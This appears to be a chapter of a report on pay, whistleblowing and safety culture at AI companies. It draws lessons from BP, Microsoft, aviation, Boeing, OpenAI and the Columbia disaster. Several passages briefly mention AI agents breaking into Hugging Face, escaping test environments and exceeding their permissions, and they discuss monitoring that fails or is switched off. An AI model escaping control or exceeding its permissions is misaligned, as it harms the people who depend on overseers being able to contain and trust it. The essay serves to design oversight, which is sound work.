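An AI company could make the same mistake with everyday harms. Bad medical advice is common enough to count, and a team might halve it in a year. If the company also gave its agents access to many more internal systems that year, the figures for medical advice would not reflect the added danger.

Injury bonuses can also discourage people from reporting injuries. If 1,000 workers each get $1,000 for a year with fewer than ten injuries, the tenth injured worker costs the workforce $1 million by reporting the injury. BP's own investigators found no direct evidence of deliberate under-reporting at Texas City, but they warned that the reward system could reduce reporting.

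Annual contracts were also a problem because the effects of cutting maintenance may take years to appear. Texas City had eight plant managers in six years. A manager who stays so briefly can save money on inspections, earn a bonus and leave the danger to a successor. The panel did not trace any failure to a particular budget cut, but according to The Independent's *BP*, the US chemical safety board linked the disaster to a 25% cut at the site.

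BP's chief executive received a bonus for 2005 40% smaller than the year before, although the company had its best financial year ever. The Baker Panel inferred that the board had penalised him at least partly for the explosion. Senior executives in refining and marketing received bonuses 13% lower on average than those of their peers elsewhere in BP. BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors, and put the plant manager on paid leave.

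By 2006 all five refineries also based part of their workers' bonuses on completing the repairs and other actions that safety audits had called for. This is a better measure than the absence of an explosion because an inspector can check a completed repair.

BP made a much larger change after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, in the same autumn it announced its new safety division. Bergin (2010) reported that Bob Dudley, by then chief executive, told staff in an October email that performance pay in the operating businesses for the fourth quarter of 2010 would depend solely on "performance in safety, compliance, silent running and operational risk management". Dudley wanted to make clear that safety came well ahead of every other priority. A spokesman denied that this was a publicity stunt and said BP would finish a wider review of incentives early the next year.

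The rule was probably useful mainly because a manager who shut down a platform that quarter could not lose a bonus for missing a production target. But Dudley announced the rule after the quarter had begun, and Bergin's report does not say how BP would measure safety. If BP used injury rates, it would have repeated the old mistake with more money at stake. Managers also knew that production would matter again in later years, when they came up for promotion. There seems to be no study of what the rule achieved, and one quarter is far too short to show any effect on rare disasters.

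### Microsoft's security reviews

Microsoft changed pay across the whole company at once. In 2023 a Chinese hacking group broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior American officials. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, called the company's security culture "inadequate" and said all senior leaders should be accountable for fixing it.

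Microsoft's *Security above all else*, published that May, promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress against security plans and milestones. Executives would review progress every week and the board every quarter. In August the company added security to every employee's performance review. According to GeekWire, employees set a security goal and discuss it with their manager, usually two or three times a year. The chief people officer told them it was not "a check-the-box compliance exercise". Reviews affect bonuses at Microsoft, but the company did not say how much the new goal would count.

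The amount can be estimated for the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Fintool's *Satya Nadella* gives his target cash bonus for the 2025 financial year as $7.5 million. Financial results determined 70% of it, and 30% depended on three operational categories, including security. The operational part paid out at about 152% of its target. If the three categories counted equally and paid at the same rate, security earned him about $1.1 million. That is a little over 1% of his total pay that year, $96.4 million, so an executive who cared only about money would focus far more on the share price.

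The sum may still have mattered as a signal, and a chief executive who has to explain any missed milestone to the board every quarter has other reasons to meet them. But a company can truthfully announce that it has tied pay to safety even when the link is this small, so the announcement should include the percentage.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that 99.6% of employees and devices had phishing-resistant sign-in protection, and that engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024. The first figure is more convincing because someone can check it, whereas engineers who know that security counts in their reviews have a reason to sound enthusiastic. Neither figure shows how much the pay rules contributed, because Microsoft also reorganised its security management and had the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working on security full time.

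The latest clear evidence that the rules were in force is from 2025. In April, Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that every employee had the security goal. Executives' bonuses for the year to June also included the security category. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million the following year and that weaker Xbox revenue had reduced his cash bonus, but it does not mention security.

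Frontier AI companies disclose much less. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe who makes decisions but seem to leave out how the company pays or promotes those people. Most of what is public is informal, such as leogao's remark that OpenAI's staff get promoted for obviously useful work. A company could easily publish how much of its executives' pay depends on safety, how it measures safety for this purpose, and whether its risk staff hold shares on the same terms as everyone else.

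### Deferred pay, promotion and recognition

Deferral means paying part of a bonus some years later, and only if no problems have been discovered in the meantime. Clawback means taking back money the company has already paid. Either could have reduced the pay of a refinery manager who cut inspections and then moved to another job.

Deferred bonuses do little to prevent very rare disasters. Suppose an executive has a $500,000 bonus deferred for three years and approves something that raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over the three years, the approval adds about $1,350 to her expected loss. If it also helps her earn another $100,000, the deferral will not stop her. Deferral works better against failures that surface within a year or two, such as a launch that the company has to reverse or a bad test result that somebody hid.

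The grounds for clawback should be narrow. It is reasonable to include concealing a result, falsifying a test and bypassing a required review, since these concern what a person did and don't depend on luck. OpenAI's former exit agreements, which let it take back the shares of departing employees who criticised it, show how a company could misuse a broader power. An independent director should decide, and the written rule should exclude criticism as a ground.

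Promotion probably affects behaviour more than either. A promotion worth $80,000 a year for as long as someone stays at a company is worth far more than a $10,000 safety bonus. The product manager in Smith and colleagues' study could not win promotion without shipping, so cancelling a dangerous launch would have meant losing a year's progress towards promotion.

A promotion panel can treat a cancelled or delayed project as an achievement if the reasons for stopping were good at the time. It should ask the risk team how the candidate behaved, because candidates will otherwise describe ordinary delays as caution. The risk team should report only facts, such as whether the candidate handed over raw data when asked. It should not be able to veto promotions, because product managers would then start flattering its reviewers.

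A company could also require a year in the risk function before promotion to the most senior product jobs. Executives would then know how tests go wrong, and people would stop seeing risk work as a dead end. The drawback is that a temporary reviewer will soon need a job in a product team. She shouldn't review the team she came from or the one she hopes to join, and permanent staff should make the final recommendation.

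Recognition is the cheapest reward, but risk staff often get less of it than researchers because much of their work is confidential. A red-teamer's best discovery may be a way to get dangerous help from a model, which the company can't publish while the method still works. Once engineers have fixed the flaw, the company can describe it in general terms and name the person who found it. Public credit also helps her reputation outside the company, which makes it easier for her to take an unpopular position at work.

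### Why error budgets fail for catastrophes

Software companies have a way to reward care without anyone having to judge it. Google's reliability engineers popularised the error budget, which is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. A release that takes it down for half an hour leaves 13.2 minutes. When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

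Developers and reliability engineers no longer need to argue about each release. Developers who want to ship quickly have a reason to test carefully, because a bad release uses up minutes of allowed downtime that would otherwise be available for later releases. If a lot of the downtime budget is left, they can take more risks.

That last feature makes the method dangerous for catastrophes. Suppose a board will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a disaster that kills thousands of people, but the company's actual risk is 1 in 100. There is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster (0.99^10). The budget would look untouched throughout, and developers following the rule would speed up. As with the 100 releases, a clean record is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Stopping releases after a disaster is also too late for its victims, whereas a service can recover from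 a half-hour outage.

A company can still set error budgets for its precautions, because they fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Suppose its monitoring produces 2,000 urgent alerts a month about the behaviour of AI agents, and it requires staff to deal with 99% of them within 30 minutes. The budget is 20 late responses a month. After the twentieth, the research teams may not start any new agents until the following month. This gives them a reason to pay for enough people to watch the alerts, but also a reason to relabel urgent alerts as routine, so the risk function has to control the labels.

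### A scheme that rewards observable work

The same idea can guide the small part of pay that remains variable for product and research staff. The hypothetical company with the biology filter could drop bonuses for launch dates and revenue, and let each product team earn up to 5% of salary for safety work that someone outside the team can check. Everyone in the team would get the same percentage. Given the experiments on scorecards, the bonus should be small, and passing the release review should never depend on it.

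People will look for ways to earn the money without doing the work, so the company should think of those ways first.

| What earns the bonus | How staff could game it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | Report one fault as ten, or get a friend to plant one | Count causes, grade them by severity and check who introduced them |
| Tests completed | Choose easy tests, or run hard ones with a weak set-up | Have the risk function fix the list in advance and repeat a few at random |
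| Concerns resolved | Close them without fixing anything, or discourage people from raising them | Let only the person who raised a concern close it, and let people raise concerns outside the team |

Paying a team by the percentage of concerns it resolves can reward it even when the most serious ones remain open. A team that resolves 38 of 40 concerns has resolved 95% of them, but the remaining two may be the only ones that could lead to a disaster, and they are likely to be the hardest to fix. The company could pay nothing for resolved concerns while any serious one is overdue. The team will then press reviewers to call fewer concerns serious, which is another reason the team should not control reviewers' pay or ratings.

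If testers found 60 faults last year and 30 this year, either the model has improved or they are searching less. Internal audit can help tell which by secretly adding known faults to a test copy of the model's safeguards. Suppose it adds 20, and the testers find 15 of them along with 45 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about three-quarters of the real faults, so there are about 60 in total and 15 are still missing. The number missing is likely to be higher, because auditors can plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of, and real ones are probably harder to find. If the testers find only eight of 20 similar planted faults next year, the company has good reason to think they have become less thorough, and it shouldn't reward them for reporting fewer real faults.

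## Making it safe and useful to report problems

Planted faults show how well testers search, but people also come across problems while doing other work. An engineer fixing a storage fault may notice that some AI agents have been running without monitoring. She will report this only if she expects that doing so won't hurt her and will lead to action.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since replayed the incident with new monitors, which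 it says flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A replay makes a monitor look more effective than it would be in live use, because the engineers already know what they want it to catch. If the lawmakers' account is right, the two employees raised the problem with people who had the power to act, but nothing obliged those people to do more than reply.

### From the person who notices to the person who can act

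Suppose an engineer finds that 40 of last month's 900 agent runs have no monitoring logs. Her manager, who is responsible for those runs, says that the logs probably got lost and that the team has a deadline. In many companies the matter would end there, without anyone lying to her or threatening her.

A good reporting channel lets an engineer report a problem directly to the risk function, so that her manager doesn't decide whether the report gets there. She fills in a short form, under her own name or anonymously. She has to describe what she saw, but she doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Many people would rather tell their manager, and that should count as a report too, provided the manager has to enter it in the same system within a day so that the company has a record of it.

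Someone in the risk function acknowledges the employee's report by Tuesday, names an investigator from outside her manager's part of the company, and tells her when she will get an answer. The deadline could be 24 hours if the problem may affect a running model, and two weeks for most other reports.

The investigator looks up the runs himself and finds that a disk failure destroyed the logs of 31 of them. The other nine had no monitoring because a researcher had switched it off to save computing power. The manager thinks this is unimportant because the nine runs were short. Their disagreement goes automatically to the chief risk officer and the head of research. If they haven't settled it within five working days, it goes to the chief executive, and then to the board's risk committee. This automatic rule spares the engineer from having to go over her manager's head. Credit Suisse began introducing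 a similar one after Archegos.

After the investigation, the person who reported the problem gets an answer that explains what the investigator found, what will change and what won't. People who never hear back tend to assume, often correctly, that nobody did anything. She can also point out mistakes in the answer, and any objection she makes stays with the file. If she reported anonymously, the company can post its answer and any questions for her under a case number that only she knows.

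The record of a report should keep the engineer's original words, the cause of the problem, and who decided what. If another engineer reports a similar gap six months later, the investigator can see that the first repair didn't work. Few people should have access to the record, since in a team of six the details of a report often reveal who wrote it.

Some reports will be trivial, and managers may worry that these will fill up the channel, but sorting reports takes little staff time. If a company gets 300 reports a year and each takes three hours on average, the work will take about half of one person's time.

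### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines.

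United's flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters and the people involved are alive to explain them. But reporting one often means admitting a mistake. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has received the reports instead.

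Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report and may phone the person who wrote it with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and send the part of the form that identifies the person back to them. They warn the FAA and airlines of urgent hazards and put many of the anonymised reports in a public database. NASA says it has received more than two million reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity.

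The FAA also offers limited immunity. Suppose a pilot accidentally leaves her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA within ten days. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still put it on her record, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she broke the rule deliberately, if the event shows that she isn't competent to fly, or if the FAA has found her in violation of another rule in the previous five years. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

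Safety specialists call this approach a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but the organisation still punishes reckless acts. Cases between the two are harder to judge, such as when someone skips a check because everyone else does. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing one person leaves the cause in place. Suppose the researcher who switched off monitoring had been told to save computing power, and nobody had told him that monitoring was compulsory. Several of his colleagues would probably have done the same, so the company should change the instructions. If he knew the rule and hid what he had done, the company should discipline him.

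An AI company can copy much of this. It could promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake that they report within ten days, and write down which cases the promise doesn't cover. It is harder to find a recipient that, like NASA, cannot punish the people who report. The risk function has some influence over careers, for instance through the facts it gives promotion panels, so the people who receive reports should have no part in providing those facts or in anything else that affects careers.

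AI companies could also share near misses through an independent body, so that they can learn from each other's in time. These reports would be harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports, because the United States has thousands of aircraft in the air at once but only a few companies train frontier models. A report about a new model escaping its test environment in July might identify the company without naming it, and the details might help someone repeat the escape.

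### Why a rise in reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. Suppose a company has 200 problems one year and staff report 10% of them, or 20. The next year it has 150 problems and staff report 40%, or 60. Reports have tripled even though the company has a quarter fewer problems. If executives treat the increase as a failure, managers will quickly find ways to reduce the number of reports.

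NASA received a few hundred reports a month in the late 1970s and more than 8,000 a month by 2019. Over the same period, fatal airline accidents in the United States became much rarer. Aircraft and training also improved, and part of the increase came from airlines forwarding reports from their own programmes, so this doesn't prove that the reports prevented accidents. But anyone who took the rising number of reports as a sign that flying was becoming less safe would have been wrong.

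To tell the two explanations apart, a company can compare reports with problems it detects in another way, as it can with planted faults. Suppose software logs cases in which an agent exceeded its permissions while an employee was watching. If employees reported 10 of the first 50 cases and 25 of the next 50, they have become more willing to report. Other good signs are more people reporting their own mistakes and people reporting problems sooner. Repeated reports of the same problem are a bad sign because they mean nobody is fixing it.

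### The expert panel on Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress then told the FAA to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, with members from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews, and met employees at six sites. It did not investigate particular accidents. Its report came out in February 2024, seven weeks after the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

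Boeing had many ways to report a problem, including a system called Speak Up, but the panel found that employees were confused about which to use and when. It worried that this confusion would discourage reporting. Many employees preferred to tell their managers. A company that adds a channel after every scandal can easily create the same confusion. It would probably do better to have one form and let the risk function route the reports.

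Employees also doubted that the channels would protect them from retaliation. Some of them worked in the unit that certifies aircraft on the FAA's behalf, where their job was to tell Boeing when an aircraft did not meet the rules. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management to protect them from interference. The panel thought this was an improvement but that they could still face retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing lays off first.

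Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce had noticeably different views of the company's safety culture. This may be partly because managers soften bad news as they pass it up, and partly because employees see what happens to colleagues who use the company's policies, whereas executives mainly see the policies themselves. The interviews do not show how often Boeing retaliated, but employees deciding whether to report a problem don't have those figures either.

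Boeing responded that it had taken important steps but had more to do. It soon announced that Speak Up reports in the first two months of 2024 were up more than 500% from a year earlier. The FAA also received more than 100 reports from Boeing whistleblowers in the first months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The door accident had made people more alert, which may explain much of both increases. Still, the rise in internal reports suggests that more employees thought Boeing would listen, while those who went to the FAA may have given up on the internal channels. A company should therefore look at internal and external reports together.

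Other evidence has been less favourable. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that his bosses had told him to shut up and moved him to another job after he raised concerns about gaps in the bodies of 787s. Boeing rejected his claims about the aircraft and said it prohibits retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. That is the kind of interference the panel feared, but the violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so they are weak evidence of whether Boeing's later reforms worked.

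### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who have left a company can often speak more freely than those who remain, unless they have signed away the right. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. The agreements had no end date and barred people from revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

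Less than a week after Piper's first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise bound both sides. The withdrawal was quick and fairly complete, but it came only after the terms became public, which the secrecy clause had helped to prevent for years.

The following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. They wanted companies to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Platformer complained that the group called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. Readers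 could not tell whether confidentiality agreements kept the group from saying more or whether it had little more to reveal.

A better exit agreement protects trade secrets, does not restrict criticism of the company, and states plainly that departing employees may still report dangers to the authorities.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California has since restricted agreements of this kind through SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains, the idea behind the law is that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Employees can help with verification because they are often the first to know that a claim is false.

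The protections apply at companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A red-teamer would normally qualify, but the engineer who noticed the missing logs while fixing a storage fault probably would not. Contractors may not be covered either, because the law refers to employees.

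Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report.

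Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation. At least every quarter, they must tell officers and directors about reports and responses, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses.

If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. Putting this burden on the company helps the employee, because the company usually holds most of the documents.

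Another California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal. That may help the storage engineer in some cases, but a company can do many dangerous things with AI without breaking a law. Companies could go further than SB 53 requires by opening the same channel to all staff and contractors and promising them the same protection, which would cost very little.

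### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

SB 53 had been in force for nine months when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October. Chan reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", but gave no specifics. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its policies on information. The company did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

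The inquiry reportedly began with a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article describing a design that improved the Astra model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt.

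Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October as a letter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its board's Safety and Security Committee and its Mission Advisory Council. They deny being the source of the article, which they say damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit models that people cannot monitor. They do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required.

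Their accounts of what led to the dismissals differ. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He and his colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies "in real time" during that period. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. He says he coordinated this with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

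In Wang's case, the company had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. If that is accurate, it is a clear example of a mistake that a just culture would not punish. Colleagues who see someone lose her job partly for such a mistake will be less likely to report their own.

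Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but security-minded people also use them routinely, and the researchers can't use deleted messages to clear themselves. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they were changing. Both could be true if the company had a clear rule against revealing secrets but none on what Korbak could tell METR.

OpenAI also had good reasons to worry about leaks. Details of a new design could help a rival and, in some cases, an attacker. Free Press Journal notes that weeks before the dismissals, authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company under such pressure may well look closely at any unexplained contact with outsiders.

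The effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo, but could not respond because the company had never raised it with them. Wang told remaining employees that those who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI made that interpretation possible by withholding its reasons.

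OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two such disputes in two and a half years suggest that the company and its safety staff had no shared understanding of what staff could show outsiders.

SB 53 probably would not have settled the matter. Korbak and Balesni worked on assessing risks, so they may well count as covered employees. But the law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and neither METR nor Greenblatt falls into either group.

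The House Democrats took up the case in their letter of 29 October, which Greg Casar of Texas led. As Constantin reports, they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

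### A rule that protects both secrets and dissent

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company could write such a policy in a page or two, before it needs one, by sorting information according to the harm its release could do.

| Information | Who outside the company may receive it | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Published results, and an employee's own opinions about risk | Anyone | None |
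| Test results, incident logs and monitoring records | Evaluators under contract, through channels that keep a copy | The named contact for that evaluator |
| Model designs, model weights and security details | Only people on a written list | An executive, in writing, for each case |
| Anything needed to report a serious danger | The board, and authorities with the legal power to receive it | None |

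The last row takes priority over the others. Without it, a company could classify evidence of a danger as secret and treat the report as a leak. The row doesn't allow an employee to send model weights to a journalist or copy thousands of files unrelated to the danger.

No list of what employees may share can cover every case, especially during an incident, so the company should name someone to answer questions about sharing in writing within one working day. The company should not punish an employee who follows the answer in good faith, even if it later changes the answer. If nobody answers, the question goes to the chief risk officer, and the employee has to wait before sharing designs or security details.

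The rule also needs a procedure for suspected leaks. The company should give the employee the allegation in writing, hear the reply, and limit any search to the suspected leak. An independent director who reviews dismissals that follow safety disputes should also review the dismissal of anyone who worked with outside evaluators in the past year. Each review should finish before the dismissal takes effect. In the meantime, the company can protect its secrets by suspending the employee's access to sensitive systems while continuing to pay them. Afterwards, it should tell staff which part of the rule the person broke, without revealing the secret.

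Under such a rule at OpenAI, Korbak would have had a written list of what METR could see, and Balesni would have had written approval for what he sent to other companies. Anyone who discussed test results with Greenblatt in disappearing messages would have known they were breaking the rule. Wang's problem needed a different precaution, which was to make borrowed access expire automatically after, say, 30 days. None of this would have identified whoever spoke to The Information, but the argument would have been about whether three people broke a known rule, which a director with access to the evidence could have decided.

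The main drawback is that conversations with outsiders become slower and more formal. Researchers often work out what worries them by talking informally with someone who knows the subject, and they may say less when the company keeps a copy. This is a good reason to keep the first row of the table broad and reserve the third for information that would do serious damage if it got out.

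## Keeping precautions in force when nothing has gone wrong

A company can get used to a problem even when staff report it promptly and see it investigated. If the same fault turns up ten times and does no harm, people start to treat it as part of normal work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, called this gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule "normalisation of deviance". Seventeen years later, much the same process contributed to the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

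### How NASA got used to falling foam

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, very hot air entered the hole and melted the wing's structure. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

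NASA's design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed debris, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. But after debris hit the shuttle on its first flight, in 1981, engineers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam from the tank kept falling on later flights, but the shuttles still landed safely.

In 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the shuttle was attached to the tank. NASA classed this as an anomaly, so somebody had to solve the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. Engineers repaired the tiles and closed the case without addressing why the foam had come off. After a similar loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". People came to use these labels almost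 interchangeably, even though only the first means that there is a danger. In practice, NASA had come to treat foam damage as routine maintenance between flights.

In October 2002, foam from the same ramp gouged the insulation on a booster rocket. Photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss it knew of from that spot, but managers refused. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, and then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. A launch delay would have threatened the schedule for building the International Space Station.

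At the review before the November launch, the manager of the tank project argued that lost foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. By his count, only three of those flights had lost foam from the ramp. Even if such a loss were dangerous half the time, there would be a one in eight chance that three in a row would do no serious harm. The other flights were little evidence of what a piece that size could do. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again, but investigators later put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten. NASA classified the foam loss as an "accepted risk" and changed nothing about the tank.

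On the second day of Columbia's last flight, photo analysts saw that foam had hit the wing harder than on any earlier flight, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Their chairman asked for military images of the shuttle in orbit. Two more requests followed on the sixth day, on behalf of the engineers assessing the strike. On the seventh day a manager phoned the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable equipment, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the request stopped. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted these three requests and eight missed opportunities to learn more.

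The engineers sent one request for images through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought they wanted the images but didn't need them. The engineers had also run software that predicted the foam might have penetrated the wing. They discounted the result because the software usually exaggerated damage, but it was designed for much smaller debris. Managers wanted proof of danger before they would ask for images, and the engineers needed the images to get that proof.

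Mission Control told the crew that experts had seen the same thing on other flights and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", according to a message quoted in Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*. Safety staff attended the meetings but challenged very little. Managers assumed that nobody could have helped the crew, but the investigators worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought them home.

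### Taking the decision away from people with a schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and be the only body able to grant exceptions. It would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Managers who needed to launch could not then have reclassified a safety problem as a maintenance matter.

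NASA had received similar advice after Challenger, when a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA apparently accepted the case for independence but set up a headquarters office without that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990. In 1999 another review found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk.

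An AI company can give its risk function the same control over exceptions. Suppose a research team wants to run agents without full monitoring for a week while engineers repair the software. The risk function may agree, but the exception expires after seven days. If the repair is late, the agents stop unless the team can offer a new reason, and a week without problems doesn't count as one. The company should also report the number of exceptions to its board. If there were three in January and 25 in June, the directors have reason to ask why, even though no one has been hurt.

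NASA had no procedure for revising its analysis of a hazard after an anomaly. If an AI company judged a failure unlikely in a safety case and that failure then happens, the company should automatically reopen the safety case.

### Five habits of high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few disasters, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five habits that these high-reliability organisations shared. The Columbia investigators used this research when they judged NASA.

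Attention to failure means treating a near miss as a sign of weakness, even though it ended well. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Self evaluation tool*, which draws lessons from the Columbia disaster, points out that most organisations never experience a catastrophe they could learn from and so need constant reminders that one is possible. Besides collecting reports of near misses, an AI company could spend half an hour a week on the most worrying one, asking what a more capable model would have done in the same situation.

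Reluctance to simplify means distrusting convenient categories. NASA called familiar problems "in-family", and once foam strikes had that label, even the largest one yet did not alarm managers. A company could require someone from another team to read the full record of an incident before anyone files it as a known issue.

High-reliability organisations also pay attention to operations, meaning what is happening today rather than what was planned. Each morning an engineer could compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored agents. If an agent were missing from the second list, somebody would have to account for it before lunch.

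Resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover when prevention fails, takes practice and some spare capacity. A company could switch off its monitoring during a drill, with harmless agents running, and time how long the research teams take to notice the agents and stop them. It should do this at night and at weekends too.

The last habit, deference to expertise, means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. It is easy to pick the wrong expert. Columbia's managers relied on a specialist in heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had hit the carbon panels at the front of the wing. An AI company could keep a list of who decides during the first hour of each kind of incident. If an agent gets out of its test environment, the list might name the engineer who built the environment, with executives taking over once she has contained the agent.

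### Why the habits may not transfer

Aircraft carriers land planes thousands of times a year, and a nuclear plant may run for decades with much the same equipment, so their staff know what normal looks like and notice small departures from it. The hazards of AI research change as models improve. A new model may be able to do something no earlier model could, or to get around a precaution that worked for three years. The most experienced people may then be the most confident in an outdated idea of the danger.

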